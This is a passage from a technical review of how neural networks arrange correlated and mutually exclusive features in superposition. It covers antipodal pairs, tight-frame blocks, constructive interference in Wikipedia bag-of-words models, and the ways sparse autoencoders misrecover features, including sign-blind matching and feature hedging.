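Pairs are so stable for two reasons. First, they are the tightest packing that avoids false readings without negative biases. Second, each feature in a pair can interfere with only one other feature, while a feature in a pentagon overlaps with four.

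Tighter shapes therefore appear only when joint occurrences are rare enough. Elhage and colleagues placed five features of different importance in a plane. At a sparsity of 80%, four of the features formed two antipodal pairs and the least important was left out. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon. The best arrangement also depends on how often each feature is active. When all five features were equally important and active on 5% of inputs, the pentagon was best. When one feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, two pairs were better, and the rare feature was left without a direction.

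All the features in these examples are independent. If they are also equally frequent and equally important, the loss is the same whichever features are paired as opposites. An antipodal pair therefore doesn't prove that its two features exclude each other. Evidence for a link to exclusion would have to show that opposite features occur together less often than other features of similar frequency.

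Summary measures can also make features look paired when they may not be. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy autoencoders with 100 independent features in 20 dimensions on a mixture of normal inputs and inputs altered to increase the loss. These models dropped more features than models trained normally. For each remaining feature, Elimadi added up its dot products with all the others. The totals clustered near −1, which Elimadi interprets as a sign of antipodal pairs. But triangles and tetrahedra also give a total of −1, because each feature has two dot products of −1/2 in a triangle and three of −1/3 in a tetrahedron.

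### Why the geometry splits into blocks

When Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of each feature, the values clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for a shape with eight features in three dimensions. Most of these shapes occupy only two or three dimensions, although the models had 30. The space had divided into small subspaces at right angles to each other, each containing one shape.

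For example, the most even way to spread five features over a sphere in three dimensions is a triangle around the equator with one feature at each pole. The three features in the triangle each have a dimensionality of 2/3, and the two at the poles each have 1/2. They don't all have an equal share of 3/5 because the triangle and the pair are separate blocks that don't interfere with each other.

The split probably occurs because squared error penalizes interference more when it accumulates on one readout. If three active features each add an error of 0.1 to the same readout, the squared error is 0.09. If those errors fall on three different readouts, the total is 0.03. Small blocks limit how many features can disturb the same readout. Elhage and colleagues warn that some of the structure seems "too elegant to be true" and could be peculiar to the toy model.

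*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives some support to this warning. It shows that arrangements which make full use of the available dimensions consist of blocks at right angles to each other, and that these blocks can be small and regular or large and less orderly. Each block must take up a whole number of dimensions, so small blocks make it harder to give some features slightly more room than others. The paper's own toy model, whose output is quadratic, always had a single large block, so the small, regular shapes depend on the details of the model.

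Ivanov and colleagues prove a version of the block result with a matrix they call the frame operator, F = WWᵀ. It is the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over all features, and it has one row and one column per dimension. In terms of F, the dimensionality of feature i is

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)

They assume that the dimensionalities add up to exactly m, the number of dimensions, which is the largest possible total. The proof then has four steps:

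1. Define ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. The sum of ℓᵢ over all features is the trace of F⁻¹F, which is m.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖wᵢ‖⁴ is at most (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ). So Dᵢ is at most ℓᵢ.
3. Since the Dᵢ and the ℓᵢ both add up to m, each Dᵢ must equal its ℓᵢ. The inequality is then an equality for every feature, which requires Fwᵢ = λwᵢ for some number λ. In other words, every feature direction is an eigenvector of F.
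4. F is symmetric, so eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are at right angles. Features with different values of λ therefore cannot interfere.

Features with the same λ form a tight frame, meaning they cover every direction in their subspace equally strongly. Each has a dimensionality of ‖wᵢ‖²/λ, where λ is 2 for an antipodal pair and 3/2 for a triangle. Ivanov and colleagues also show how to identify a block's exact shape from its table of dot products. For example, a block with one more feature than dimensions is a simplex if its directions add up to zero.

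Shi and colleagues credit the limit on total dimensionality and the division into tight frames to the 2022 work on capacity. Ivanov and colleagues mainly add the method for identifying shapes and the evidence that trained models come close to the assumption. They trained 3,200 toy autoencoders with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsity from 0 to 0.99. The dimensionalities added up to approximately m throughout, but they did not prove that training must produce this result. The very sparse models, which are the most relevant to rare features, deviated slightly, with a few features spread over several eigenspaces.

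The theorem also doesn't separate two antipodal pairs at right angles, because both have λ = 2 and so belong to the same eigenspace. Features can also have λ = 2 and a dimensionality of 1/2 without forming antipodal pairs, as do four directions in a plane at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The same would be true of the two sets of ten correlated features if each set formed an exact orthogonal basis.

The theorem does not involve exclusion. Swapping the directions of two features leaves F unchanged, so F contains no information about which features share a block. Like the dimensionality score, F is also the same whether two features form an antipodal pair or point the same way. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for two independent features in one dimension without biases. When both features are important and not very sparse, the best solution can be to give them the same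 direction, each with length 1/√2. Their dimensionalities are then 1/2 each and add up to 1, so this "confused feature" satisfies the assumption just as well as an antipodal pair.

### Does the data determine the arrangement?

If co-occurrence shapes the geometry, networks trained on the same correlated data from different random starting weights should arrange the features similarly. When features are independent and interchangeable, the networks should share only the overall shape, since any feature can take any place in it.

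Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with small classifiers. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into m dimensions, with m smaller than k, then computes a score for each class. It has no ReLU and learns separate weights for storing and reading.

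They compared three kinds of training data. In the uncorrelated condition, every piece of evidence is active or inactive independently. In the paired condition, each piece of evidence for one class is coupled to a piece for another class, so that both are active together. In the global condition, the classes form a cycle. Each input has a random phase φ, and evidence for class j is active with probability

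pⱼ = p_base + A · cos(φ + 2πj/k)

so that neighboring classes in the cycle tend to be active together.

For each condition and size, they trained ten models from different random seeds and listed the cosine similarities between all pairs of class directions in each model. They then correlated the lists for each of the 45 pairs of models. A correlation of 1 means two models have the same classes at the same relative angles.

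| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Paired | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes, 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

(Average similarity between models, from Stevinson and colleagues.)

Correlations in the data constrain the arrangement, and strong ones almost determine it. Pairing forces partners to right angles, as in the experiments with correlated sets, and leaves the other angles free. This probably explains why pairing has less effect as the number of classes grows. If every class has one partner, pairing fixes 3 of the 15 angles between six classes, but only 45 of the 4,005 angles between ninety. The global condition, by contrast, affects every pair of classes and fixes their order around the circle.

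None of the three conditions contains exclusive features, though the global condition comes closest. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the phase is fixed, the average probability that evidence for two classes half a cycle apart is active at the same time is p_base² − A²/2. Since probabilities can't be negative, A is at most p_base, so such classes still occur together at least half as often as independent ones would. The similarity score also measures only whether the models agree with each other, so it would be just as high if they all put anti-correlated classes at right angles.

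The toy autoencoder has to use the same vector to store and to read a feature. The classifiers in this experiment could use different vectors, but the two ended up pointing in approximately the same direction. This makes it less likely that the vectors align only when the design forces them to, at least in a network this simple.

### From a few features to many

The exclusive-pair experiment had four features, and even the models that produced the plateau at 1/2 represented only about sixty. Elhage and colleagues found that size mattered little within the range they tested, since doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned. But Guo and colleagues associate antipodal pairs and other regular shapes with models that have few dimensions and few features active at once. In their much larger models, with an average of 50 features active at once, they could predict the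 loss well just by treating the overlaps as random noise.

The planted data are also much simpler than real data. The features in an exclusive set never occur together, are equally frequent, and are independent of features outside the set. A feature of real text might never occur with a second feature, usually occur with a third, and sometimes occur with thousands of others. Its direction can't be opposite every feature it never occurs with and at right angles to every feature it does occur with, so even a perfectly trained network could only approximate that arrangement.

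## Trained models whose feature correlations come from text

Features in real text have much messier correlations than the exclusive and correlated sets in these experiments. Prieto and colleagues therefore trained the toy autoencoder on features whose correlations come from Wikipedia. They found that overlap between features that occur together can improve the reconstruction, an effect they call constructive interference. This effect is also a second reason why a network may give opposite directions to features that rarely occur together.

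### Twelve months in a cycle

Alongside the text experiments, Prieto and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with twelve yes-or-no features, one for each month. Each sample starts from a point on the yearly cycle, and each month's feature turns on independently with a probability that depends on the month's distance from that point. With the default settings, the probability is 95% for the month at the point itself, 91% one month away, 62% two months away, 12% three months away, and 0.1% half a year away.

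These features are far from sparse. Each month is active in about 36% of samples, and about four months are active at once. Months half a year apart occur together in only 0.5% of samples, compared with the 13% expected if they were independent. Their correlation is −0.53, close to the −0.56 they would have if they never occurred together.

The learned arrangement depended on the number of dimensions. With fewer than six, the ReLU autoencoder learned the same solution as a linear autoencoder and placed the months in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in antipodal pairs. With twelve, each month had its own dimension.

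A rough calculation from the settings of the dataset shows why the switch happens near six.

| Dimensions | Best linear solution | Antipodal pairs of months half a year apart, other months dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

(Average squared error per sample, added up over all twelve months. Dropping every month would give 2.75.)

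In four dimensions, antipodal pairs can fit only eight of the twelve months, so the network has to drop the other four. In six dimensions, all twelve fit. In five dimensions, the antipodal pairs and the circle come out nearly equal, but the trained models still used the circle, probably because the ReLU improves on the linear figures by setting negative readings to zero.

Exclusion makes a large difference here because the features are so frequent. If two independent features this frequent shared a dimension, the network would avoid at most 15% of the loss from dropping one of them. When months half a year apart share a dimension, the network avoids about 95% of that loss.

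### How overlap can help

Antipodal pairs work by filtering. The ReLU removes the negative overlap, which saves space but contributes nothing to the reading of either month.

In the circle, overlap does most of the work. The best linear solution in two dimensions gives each month a direction with a squared length of 1/6, so the dot product of two months is a sixth of the cosine of the angle between them. Each readout also has a bias of 0.36, the average value of a month. Suppose the months from November to March are active:

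1. January's own direction contributes only 0.17 to its readout.
2. December and February add 0.14 each, and November and March add 0.08 each. The total is 0.62.
3. The bias raises this to 0.98, very close to the correct value of 1.
4. July receives −0.62 from the same five months. The bias raises this to −0.26, and the ReLU turns it into zero.

The network stores only two numbers, which give a position on the yearly cycle, and it reconstructs every month from that position. This works well for typical samples but badly for unusual ones. For example, when only January is active, the readout is 0.52 for January and 0.50 for February.

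The linear solution also needs much smaller weights. A filtering solution has to give each feature a direction of length about 1, because the feature must produce its own reading at full strength. For n features, the squared lengths add up to about n. In the linear solution they add up to m, the number of dimensions, however many features there are. The total is 2 instead of 12 for the months in a plane, and 200 instead of about 10,000 for 10,000 features in 200 dimensions.

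Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that is common in language model training, therefore favors the linear solution. A tight bottleneck also favors it, as the table shows. A network with few dimensions can use them either to filter a small number of features accurately or to store the main patterns in which many features occur together, and storing the patterns reduces the loss more when the correlations are strong.

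### Opposite directions from either mechanism

January and July have a cosine similarity of −1 both in the circle of months and when they form an antipodal pair. In the circle, the negative dot product correctly lowers January's reading when July is active, because the two seldom occur together and July is therefore evidence against January. In the antipodal pair, the negative dot product carries no useful information about January, and the readout works because the ReLU discards it.

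Prieto and colleagues distinguish linear from non-linear superposition by replacing the ReLU decoder with a linear one. They score each feature by R², which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the feature's variance. R² is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. A feature is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with others and a linear decoder still recovers it to within the chosen tolerance. It is in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can recover it that well.

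Shi and colleagues calculate R² for an antipodal pair of independent yes-or-no features, each active with probability p. The ReLU decoder reaches 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.99 at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder reaches exactly 1/2, no matter how rare the features are.

It is easy to extend this result to correlated features. If the two features are equally frequent and have correlation φ, their shared activation h = x₁ − x₂ has a covariance of σ²(1 − φ) with x₁ and a variance of 2σ²(1 − φ), where σ² is the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder therefore reaches

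R² = (1 − φ)/2

For exclusive features, φ is −p/(1 − p), so the score is 1/(2(1 − p)). It is 0.505 at p = 0.01, 0.56 at p = 0.1 and 1 at p = 0.5.

The test therefore works well for rare features, where filtering gives nearly perfect recovery and a linear decoder recovers only about half the variance. It works less well for frequent ones. At p = 0.5, exactly one of two exclusive features is active at any time, so the pair is a single yes-or-no variable that a linear decoder can read without a ReLU. For the artificial months, which lie in between, a linear decoder would score 0.77 on an antipodal pair.

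*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) proposes a score for how much two features in a sparse autoencoder disturb each other, which neither the angle nor the R² score measures. It multiplies the dot product of the two decoder directions by the average product of the latents' strengths, so it is zero for latents that never fire together, whatever the angle between them.

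### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

To study features with realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used a setting they call bag-of-words superposition. Each input is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which words occur in a short stretch of text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The autoencoder is trained to compress this list into a few hundred dimensions and reconstruct it. Each feature is a word, and because the researchers know the value of every feature, they can still apply the linear-decoder test.

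With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings had similar directions, and verbs, proper names and sports terms formed visible clusters. Science words formed a larger cluster that contained smaller ones for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clustering weakened with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought it back, as we would expect if the clusters come from the linear solution.

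These clusters also appeared among words with an R² below 0.3, so words can cluster even when the network represents them poorly. If several chemistry terms usually occur together, a network can learn to place them near each other, and so reconstruct the general topic, long before it can tell which of the terms is present.

The months again formed a circle. In Wikipedia, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the main directions of variation in the data already arrange the months in a ring. The learned directions formed the same ring, and seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" aligned with the months they tend to accompany. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were at right angles.

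That score shows the months don't depend on the ReLU, but it doesn't show that their overlap helps. A linear decoder can learn reading vectors that differ from the feature directions, and these can separate any twelve linearly independent directions, even if they overlap a lot. The months extend beyond the plane of the circle, forming a wave along at least one other dimension.

Better evidence for constructive interference comes from comparing how well the network reconstructs a word alone and in context. It reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an R² near zero when each was the only word in the input, but above 0.5 in real text. In 81% of the test samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. "Christmas" had a reading of 0.2 on its own, and words such as "December" raised it toward 1. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure that tends to occur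 with "barometric" and "inHg", context helped in every sample.

The network also used filtering for the same words. When a text contained words that usually accompany "Beatles" but not "Beatles" itself, a negative bias and the ReLU kept the output for "Beatles" at zero. That bias also lowers the output when the word does occur, so the network is likely to miss "Beatles" in an unrelated context. A network can therefore use both mechanisms for one feature, and the two labels are best understood as the ends of a scale.

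Prieto and colleagues applied the linear-decoder test to the words in an 800-dimensional model, using a threshold of 0.5. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. About 5,400 words were in neither group. Under the definitions, either their directions overlap with no others or neither decoder recovers them well enough.

The threshold is poorly suited to judging antipodal pairs. If it applies to R², an independent pair would score exactly at the threshold, and an exclusive pair would score slightly above it and count as linear. Real words also overlap with many others, which should usually lower their scores, but a different threshold would probably change the counts.

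The words that need a ReLU are mostly the rarer ones, and whether two rare features exclude each other or are merely independent hardly affects the loss. Filtering therefore seems to be most common where pairing mutually exclusive features, rather than independent ones, reduces the loss least.

The structure also depends on the number of dimensions. As Prieto and colleagues increased it, the months lost their circular arrangement and moved toward right angles, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are less frequent, stayed ordered for longer. Elhage and colleagues' toy models likewise moved correlated features to right angles once there were enough dimensions. Longer stretches of text had the opposite effect. More words were active per input, their correlations were stronger, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output.

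### What opposite places on a circle mean

The circle of months appears in plots made with principal component analysis, which first subtracts the average of the twelve vectors. Two months on opposite sides of the circle therefore point in opposite directions only relative to that average. Their original vectors can still have a positive dot product, so the circle does not show that the months form six antipodal pairs.

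Judging by *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), this probably happens with word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often words appear near each other. In the paper's theory, with enough dimensions, the dot product of two embeddings reproduces a normalized measure of how often the words occur together. This measure is positive if the words occur together more often than they would if they were independent. For the months, it falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. An exponential curve never goes below zero, so even months half a year apart would have a positive dot product.

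Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the circle would still form without the co-occurrences that seem to produce it. They took the co-occurrence table for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia, removed the entries for pairs of months, and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months, excluding "May", which has other meanings, still formed a circle in the correct order. The dot products between them came close to the removed values.

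This works because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. These words are enough to place the months. In a smaller test, a handful of them restored the order, while number words did not. In the underlying theory, the seasonal pattern gets stronger with the number of seasonal words. Changing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects it.

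In a compressed representation, the angle between two words depends on how often they occur together and on which other words they occur with. Two features that never occur together could therefore get similar directions if they appear in similar contexts. Word embeddings have no ReLU, so this result concerns only the linear mechanism, but it is a good reason not to expect that mutually exclusive features in a language model will usually point in opposite directions.

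### Arrangements that encode a value

A circle or a line can also appear when the data contain no correlations. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of features. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether a token is the word *cat*. A value-coding feature is a number, such as an angle or a coordinate, that a linear function can compute from the activations.

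They trained one network to add two whole numbers modulo 113, where the result starts again from zero after 112. They trained another to output the compass direction from one city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no two numbers and no two cities were correlated.

Both networks nevertheless learned highly ordered arrangements. The numbers formed circles, because the network used sines and cosines to add them. The cities formed a map, and linear probes trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an average R² of 0.98.

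The networks also relied on these values to solve their tasks, as the researchers showed by removing parts of the representation.

| | Compass directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding part | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding part | 22.4% | 3.1% |

(Accuracy, from Prieto and colleagues.)

In both cases, the value-coding part took up less than a tenth of the dimensions.

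Each of the two input positions holds one city at a time, so any two cities exclude each other in that position. Seattle and Miami lie at opposite corners of the learned map, while Seattle and Portland lie close together. Both pairs are equally exclusive, so the difference in distance comes entirely from the cities' coordinates. If we described "western city" and "eastern city" as separate features, they would look like an exclusive, antipodal pair, but the network would be storing one number, the longitude.

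Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement matches the pattern in which the features occur together. If it does, correlation is probably the cause. Otherwise, the network may be coding a value that its task requires. This test works for their two artificial tasks but is harder to apply to text. Karkada and colleagues found that nearby US states tend to occur together in Wikipedia, and a model in which co-occurrence depends only on distance roughly reproduced the main patterns in the states' embeddings. A map inside a language model could therefore come from word statistics, from a need to compute with locations, or from both.

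### From word presence to language models

The bag-of-words autoencoder is still very different from a language model. It uses the same vectors to store and to read features, which a language model doesn't have to do. It also has to reconstruct its input, while a language model has to predict the next token and may not need to recover most words accurately.

In a somewhat more realistic test, Prieto and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on WikiText-103 to report at each position which words had already appeared in the text. The features again formed clusters, and the months again formed a circle in order. However, the task still concerned only the presence of words. A language model's features probably include grammar, topics and plans for later text, and nobody has directly measured how these are correlated.

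No mathematical account fully explains when filtering or constructive interference predominates, either. The table for the twelve months shows which does for one very regular dataset. Guo and colleagues can predict when a large toy autoencoder starts to represent all of its features, but they assume that the features are independent, which rules out constructive interference. Shi and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of correlated features depends on the distribution of their values and the training objective as well as the correlations, so knowing that two features rarely occur together is not enough to predict the angle between them.

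## Sparse autoencoders tested where the true features are known

Even if a language model stores exclusive features in antipodal pairs, an SAE trained on its activations might not show them. Researchers can test for this in artificial settings, where they choose the features themselves.

### The right angles for the wrong features

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained the toy autoencoder on two sets of two exclusive features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had used the same arrangement, but in this version every input contains exactly one feature from each set, so each feature is active on half of all inputs. The network stored each set as an antipodal pair. This fits the pair calculation, in which exclusive features share a dimension without error at any frequency, but it surprised Anders and colleagues a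 little because features this frequent are not sparse.

The features x₁ and x₂ lie at opposite ends of a horizontal axis, and y₁ and y₂ lie at opposite ends of a vertical one. The researchers trained SAEs on the network's activations, with a penalty on the sum of the latents, and tried 25 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength. Most of the SAEs learned the diagonals instead of the planted directions, with one latent for x₁ together with y₁, another for x₁ together with y₂, and so on. When the two active features always had the same value, only one of five SAEs trained with the same settings had a latent for any planted feature. When the values were independent, the SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently.

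The four diagonals also form two antipodal pairs at right angles, so the angles between the decoder directions are the same as in a correct dictionary, even though every latent is a mixture. Adding a penalty on the cosine similarities between decoder directions didn't help, because rotating all four directions by 45 degrees leaves those similarities unchanged.

The record of which latents fire together can also misrepresent which features occur together. When the two values are equal, each activation vector lies exactly on one diagonal, so only one latent needs to fire. No two of the four latents then fire together, although x₁ and y₁ occur together on a quarter of the inputs.

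The penalty explains much of this. If the active features have values a and b, exact reconstruction with the planted directions needs latents that sum to a + b. With the diagonals, the latents sum to √2 times the larger of a and b, which is usually less. Anders and colleagues also trained SAEs on data in which some inputs contained only one active feature. For those inputs, the planted directions give the smaller sum, a instead of √2a.

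| Inputs with only one active feature | Planted directions | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.77 |

(Average sum of the latents for exact reconstruction, when the values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.)

The planted directions incur a lower penalty once about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. When 75% of inputs did, more of the best SAEs found the planted features, but many still didn't. The penalty can't easily explain those failures, so training probably got stuck. One reader had noticed the same problem in the first dataset, where many SAEs failed to reach the solution that was best by their own training objective.

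Another reader objected in the comments that the SAEs had not failed, because an SAE receives only the activations, and these contain no information about which directions the researchers had in mind. Anders agreed that a different set of features could have generated the same data.

The objection is convincing when the two values are equal, because four diagonal features, one active at a time, are then the simplest description of the data. It is weaker when the values are independent, because the activations then fill a square with sides parallel to the planted axes. Positions along those axes are independent of each other, while positions along the two diagonals are not. A method that searches for independent components could use this to find the planted axes, but an SAE's training objective rewards small latent activations instead.

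Even that method could not show that the horizontal axis holds two features. On every input, exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is active, so x₁ − x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, as a single signed variable could be.

### One latent for both ends of a line

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports a larger test, using a toy autoencoder with 32 independent features and 8 dimensions. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs, and each was 10% less important than the one before. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22.

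Bal then trained TopK and L1 SAEs, each with 128 latents, on the activations. L1 SAEs are the early design, which penalizes the sum of the latents. Bal counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some decoder direction was at least 0.90.

| SAE | Latents active per input | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 100% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 11% |
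| L1, strong penalty | 4.4 | 77% |
| L1, weak penalty | 14.7 | 15% |

(Share of the 22 represented features, averaged over three training runs, from Bal.)

On average, only about 1.1 of the 22 features are active at once, so an SAE with 13 active latents has far more active latents than necessary. Bal also measured how much the L1 penalty shrinks the latents by keeping the same ones active and choosing their best strengths. This raised the strengths by 22.5% in the L1 SAE and left them almost unchanged in the TopK SAE.

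Bal then tested whether the recovered directions affected the model's outputs, using a good SAE (k = 4) and a degraded one (k = 13). Bal matched each represented feature to the latent with the highest unsigned cosine similarity. In the first test, Bal used inputs on which only that feature was active, set the matched latent to zero, and measured how much the feature's output fell compared with the average change in the other outputs. In the second, called steering, Bal left the feature off, forced the latent on, and measured how much the feature's output rose.

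In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired in 500 samples containing their feature, so setting them to zero had no effect. Bal calls such matches causally inert. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 were inert. Only one of these 17 had passed the recovery test, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, and the other 16 were already poor matches. Bal nevertheless describes the 17 as 77% of the features that passed the test.

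Bal later repeated the training with a fully reproducible procedure. In the good SAE, all 22 features passed, and again 2 were inert. In the degraded SAE, 18 passed, and 3 of those were inert. Bal attributes the different counts to the new procedure, which led to different weights. But only about a tenth of the features had passed at k = 13 in the earlier runs, and a change that large makes any single figure for the degraded SAE unreliable.

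The two inert matches in the good SAE are more informative, because both came from antipodal pairs of features. Features 1 and 8 pointed in almost exactly opposite directions in the toy autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of −0.9998. Latent 78 was the best match for both. It pointed along feature 1 and fired on every sample of feature 1 but on none of feature 8. Features 0 and 5 shared latent 22 in the same way.

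Unsigned cosine similarity hides this because it counts 0.9997 and −0.9997 as equally good matches, even though a latent that can't go negative responds to only one end of its line. Better training doesn't solve the problem, since an SAE that learns the line more precisely gets an even higher unsigned score for the feature at the wrong end. Keeping the sign and requiring a positive match does solve it.

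The three inert matches in the degraded SAE had the same cause, which makes five cases. These involve only three different pairs of features, because two of the pairs appear in both SAEs. In all five cases, removing the latent had no effect on the feature at the wrong end, but steering with the latent worked very well. When Bal forced latent 78 to a negative value, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. Bal concludes that such features can be steered but not monitored through the same latent. The steering result is to be expected, since a negative multiple of latent 78's direction is feature 8's direction.

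The reconstruction error suggests that the good SAE had more than one latent for some antipodal pairs, although Bal assumes it had only one for each. Features 5 and 8 are each active on 5% of inputs, with an average squared value of 1/3 when active. If their directions have length 1, failing to reconstruct either feature would add about 0.033 to the average squared error. The SAEs with k = 4 had an average error of only about 0.011, so other latents probably reconstruct these two features. One of them might point in almost exactly the opposite direction to latent 78 and fire whenever feature 8 is active.

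Bal reports only the best unsigned match for each feature, so it is unclear whether the second latent exists. If it does, the dictionary contains the antipodal pair, and anyone could monitor feature 8 by choosing the right latent. A signed search of the same SAEs would show whether it exists.

### Eight features per dimension

Antipodal pairs may also be missing from the model itself. In a separate experiment, Bal trained toy autoencoders with 20 dimensions and between 20 and 160 equally important features. With 160 features, each active on 1% of inputs, every feature had a dimensionality of about 0.08.

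The features' directions had an average squared length of 1.4, so the low score does not mean that the network had dropped them. Each feature overlaps a little with many others instead of a lot with one, which Bal calls diffuse sharing.

The score also limits how much an opposite partner could matter. If all directions have the same length, a dimensionality of 0.08 means that a feature's squared cosine similarities with the other 159 add up to about 11.5. The score doesn't rule out antipodal pairs, but an exactly opposite partner would contribute only 1 to this sum, which is less than a tenth of the overlap.

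Rare features can also appear to be in superposition simply because training stopped too early. In these experiments, 20 features in 20 dimensions had no need to share, yet at 99% sparsity about 82% of them seemed to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, each feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions take longer to settle.

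### A small check on GPT-2

Bal applied the same tests to a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model's true features aren't known, so Bal had to estimate their directions. For each of 83 concepts, Bal wrote eight sentences that involved the concept and eight that didn't, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations as the concept's direction.

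Only 7 of the 83 concepts had a matching latent, even with the required cosine similarity lowered to 0.5. One of those seven latents never fired when its concept was present. This shows that inert matches can occur in a real SAE, but seven matches are too few to give a useful estimate of how often, since one in seven is compatible with a true rate between 0.4% and 58%.

Some latents were also the nearest match for several unrelated concepts. One was the nearest match for eight, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Its cosine similarities to them had absolute values between 0.30 and 0.70, and some were positive and others negative. This resembles latent 78, but the matches are much weaker and don't support the same conclusion. Two directions with cosine similarities of 0.9997 and −0.9997 to the same latent must be almost exactly opposite. If the similarities are 0.5 and −0.5, the two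 directions could have any cosine similarity from −1 to 0.5.

Bal does not settle what causes these overlaps. The method of estimating directions may be responsible, since sentences written from a shared template produced even more of them.

### How an anti-correlated feature enters a decoder direction

The SAEs discussed so far had plenty of latents. An SAE trained on a language model probably has fewer latents than the model has features, and correlations between features can then change its decoder directions. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies the smallest possible case, in which an SAE has one latent and the data has two features whose directions are at right angles.

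Feature 1 is active on 25% of inputs. Feature 2 is active on 10% of the inputs that contain feature 1 and on 20% of the others, so the two are anti-correlated. Both have the value 1 when active. Ideally, the latent would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2. Suppose that it fires with strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is active. The best reconstruction then follows in three steps:

1. When the latent is off, the SAE outputs only its decoder bias. Feature 2 has an average value of 0.2 on these inputs, so the bias that minimizes squared error contains 0.2 times the direction of feature 2.
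2. When the latent is on, the average value of feature 2 is only 0.1. The bias alone would put the reconstruction too high by 0.1.
3. The latent corrects this by subtracting 0.1 times the direction of feature 2. Its decoder direction becomes f₁ − 0.1 f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the two feature directions.

The latent now has a cosine similarity of about −0.1 with feature 2, although the true directions are at right angles. In general, the added component equals the frequency of feature 2 when feature 1 is present minus its frequency when feature 1 is absent. It is positive for positively correlated features and zero for independent ones.

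The trained SAEs followed this pattern. The latent contained a negative component of feature 2 when the features were anti-correlated and none when they were independent. When feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, on 20% of the inputs where feature 1 was present, the component was positive and about a quarter as large as that of feature 1. The calculation gives a fifth, probably because it leaves out feature 2's effect on how strongly the trained latent fires.

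Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging. A strong enough penalty on the latents can prevent it when the features are positively correlated, but not when they are negatively correlated. This is because the penalty discourages a positive component in the encoder, which makes the latent fire more often, but not a negative component, which doesn't. An SAE with two latents recovered both features perfectly, even though they were still anti-correlated.

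The effect is tiny for rare features. If two exclusive features are each active on 1% of inputs, the component is −0.0101, equal to their correlation. As with the loss in the toy autoencoder, exclusion noticeably affects the SAE only if at least one feature is fairly frequent. But a latent in a language model's SAE could pick up small components of thousands of missing features at once.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the new latents represent those features. This happened more than random directions would explain. The effect was strongest in SAEs with about 4,000 latents or fewer, but it was still present with 65,536.

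In one example, a new latent fired on stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most fired on "rel", an attribute common in such links. These two features are positively correlated, and the overall measure doesn't separate positive from negative components. The experiment therefore confirms hedging in general but doesn't show how often anti-correlated features enter a latent. Hedging differs from feature absorption, in which a specific latent keeps a more general one from firing.

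### The wrong number of active latents

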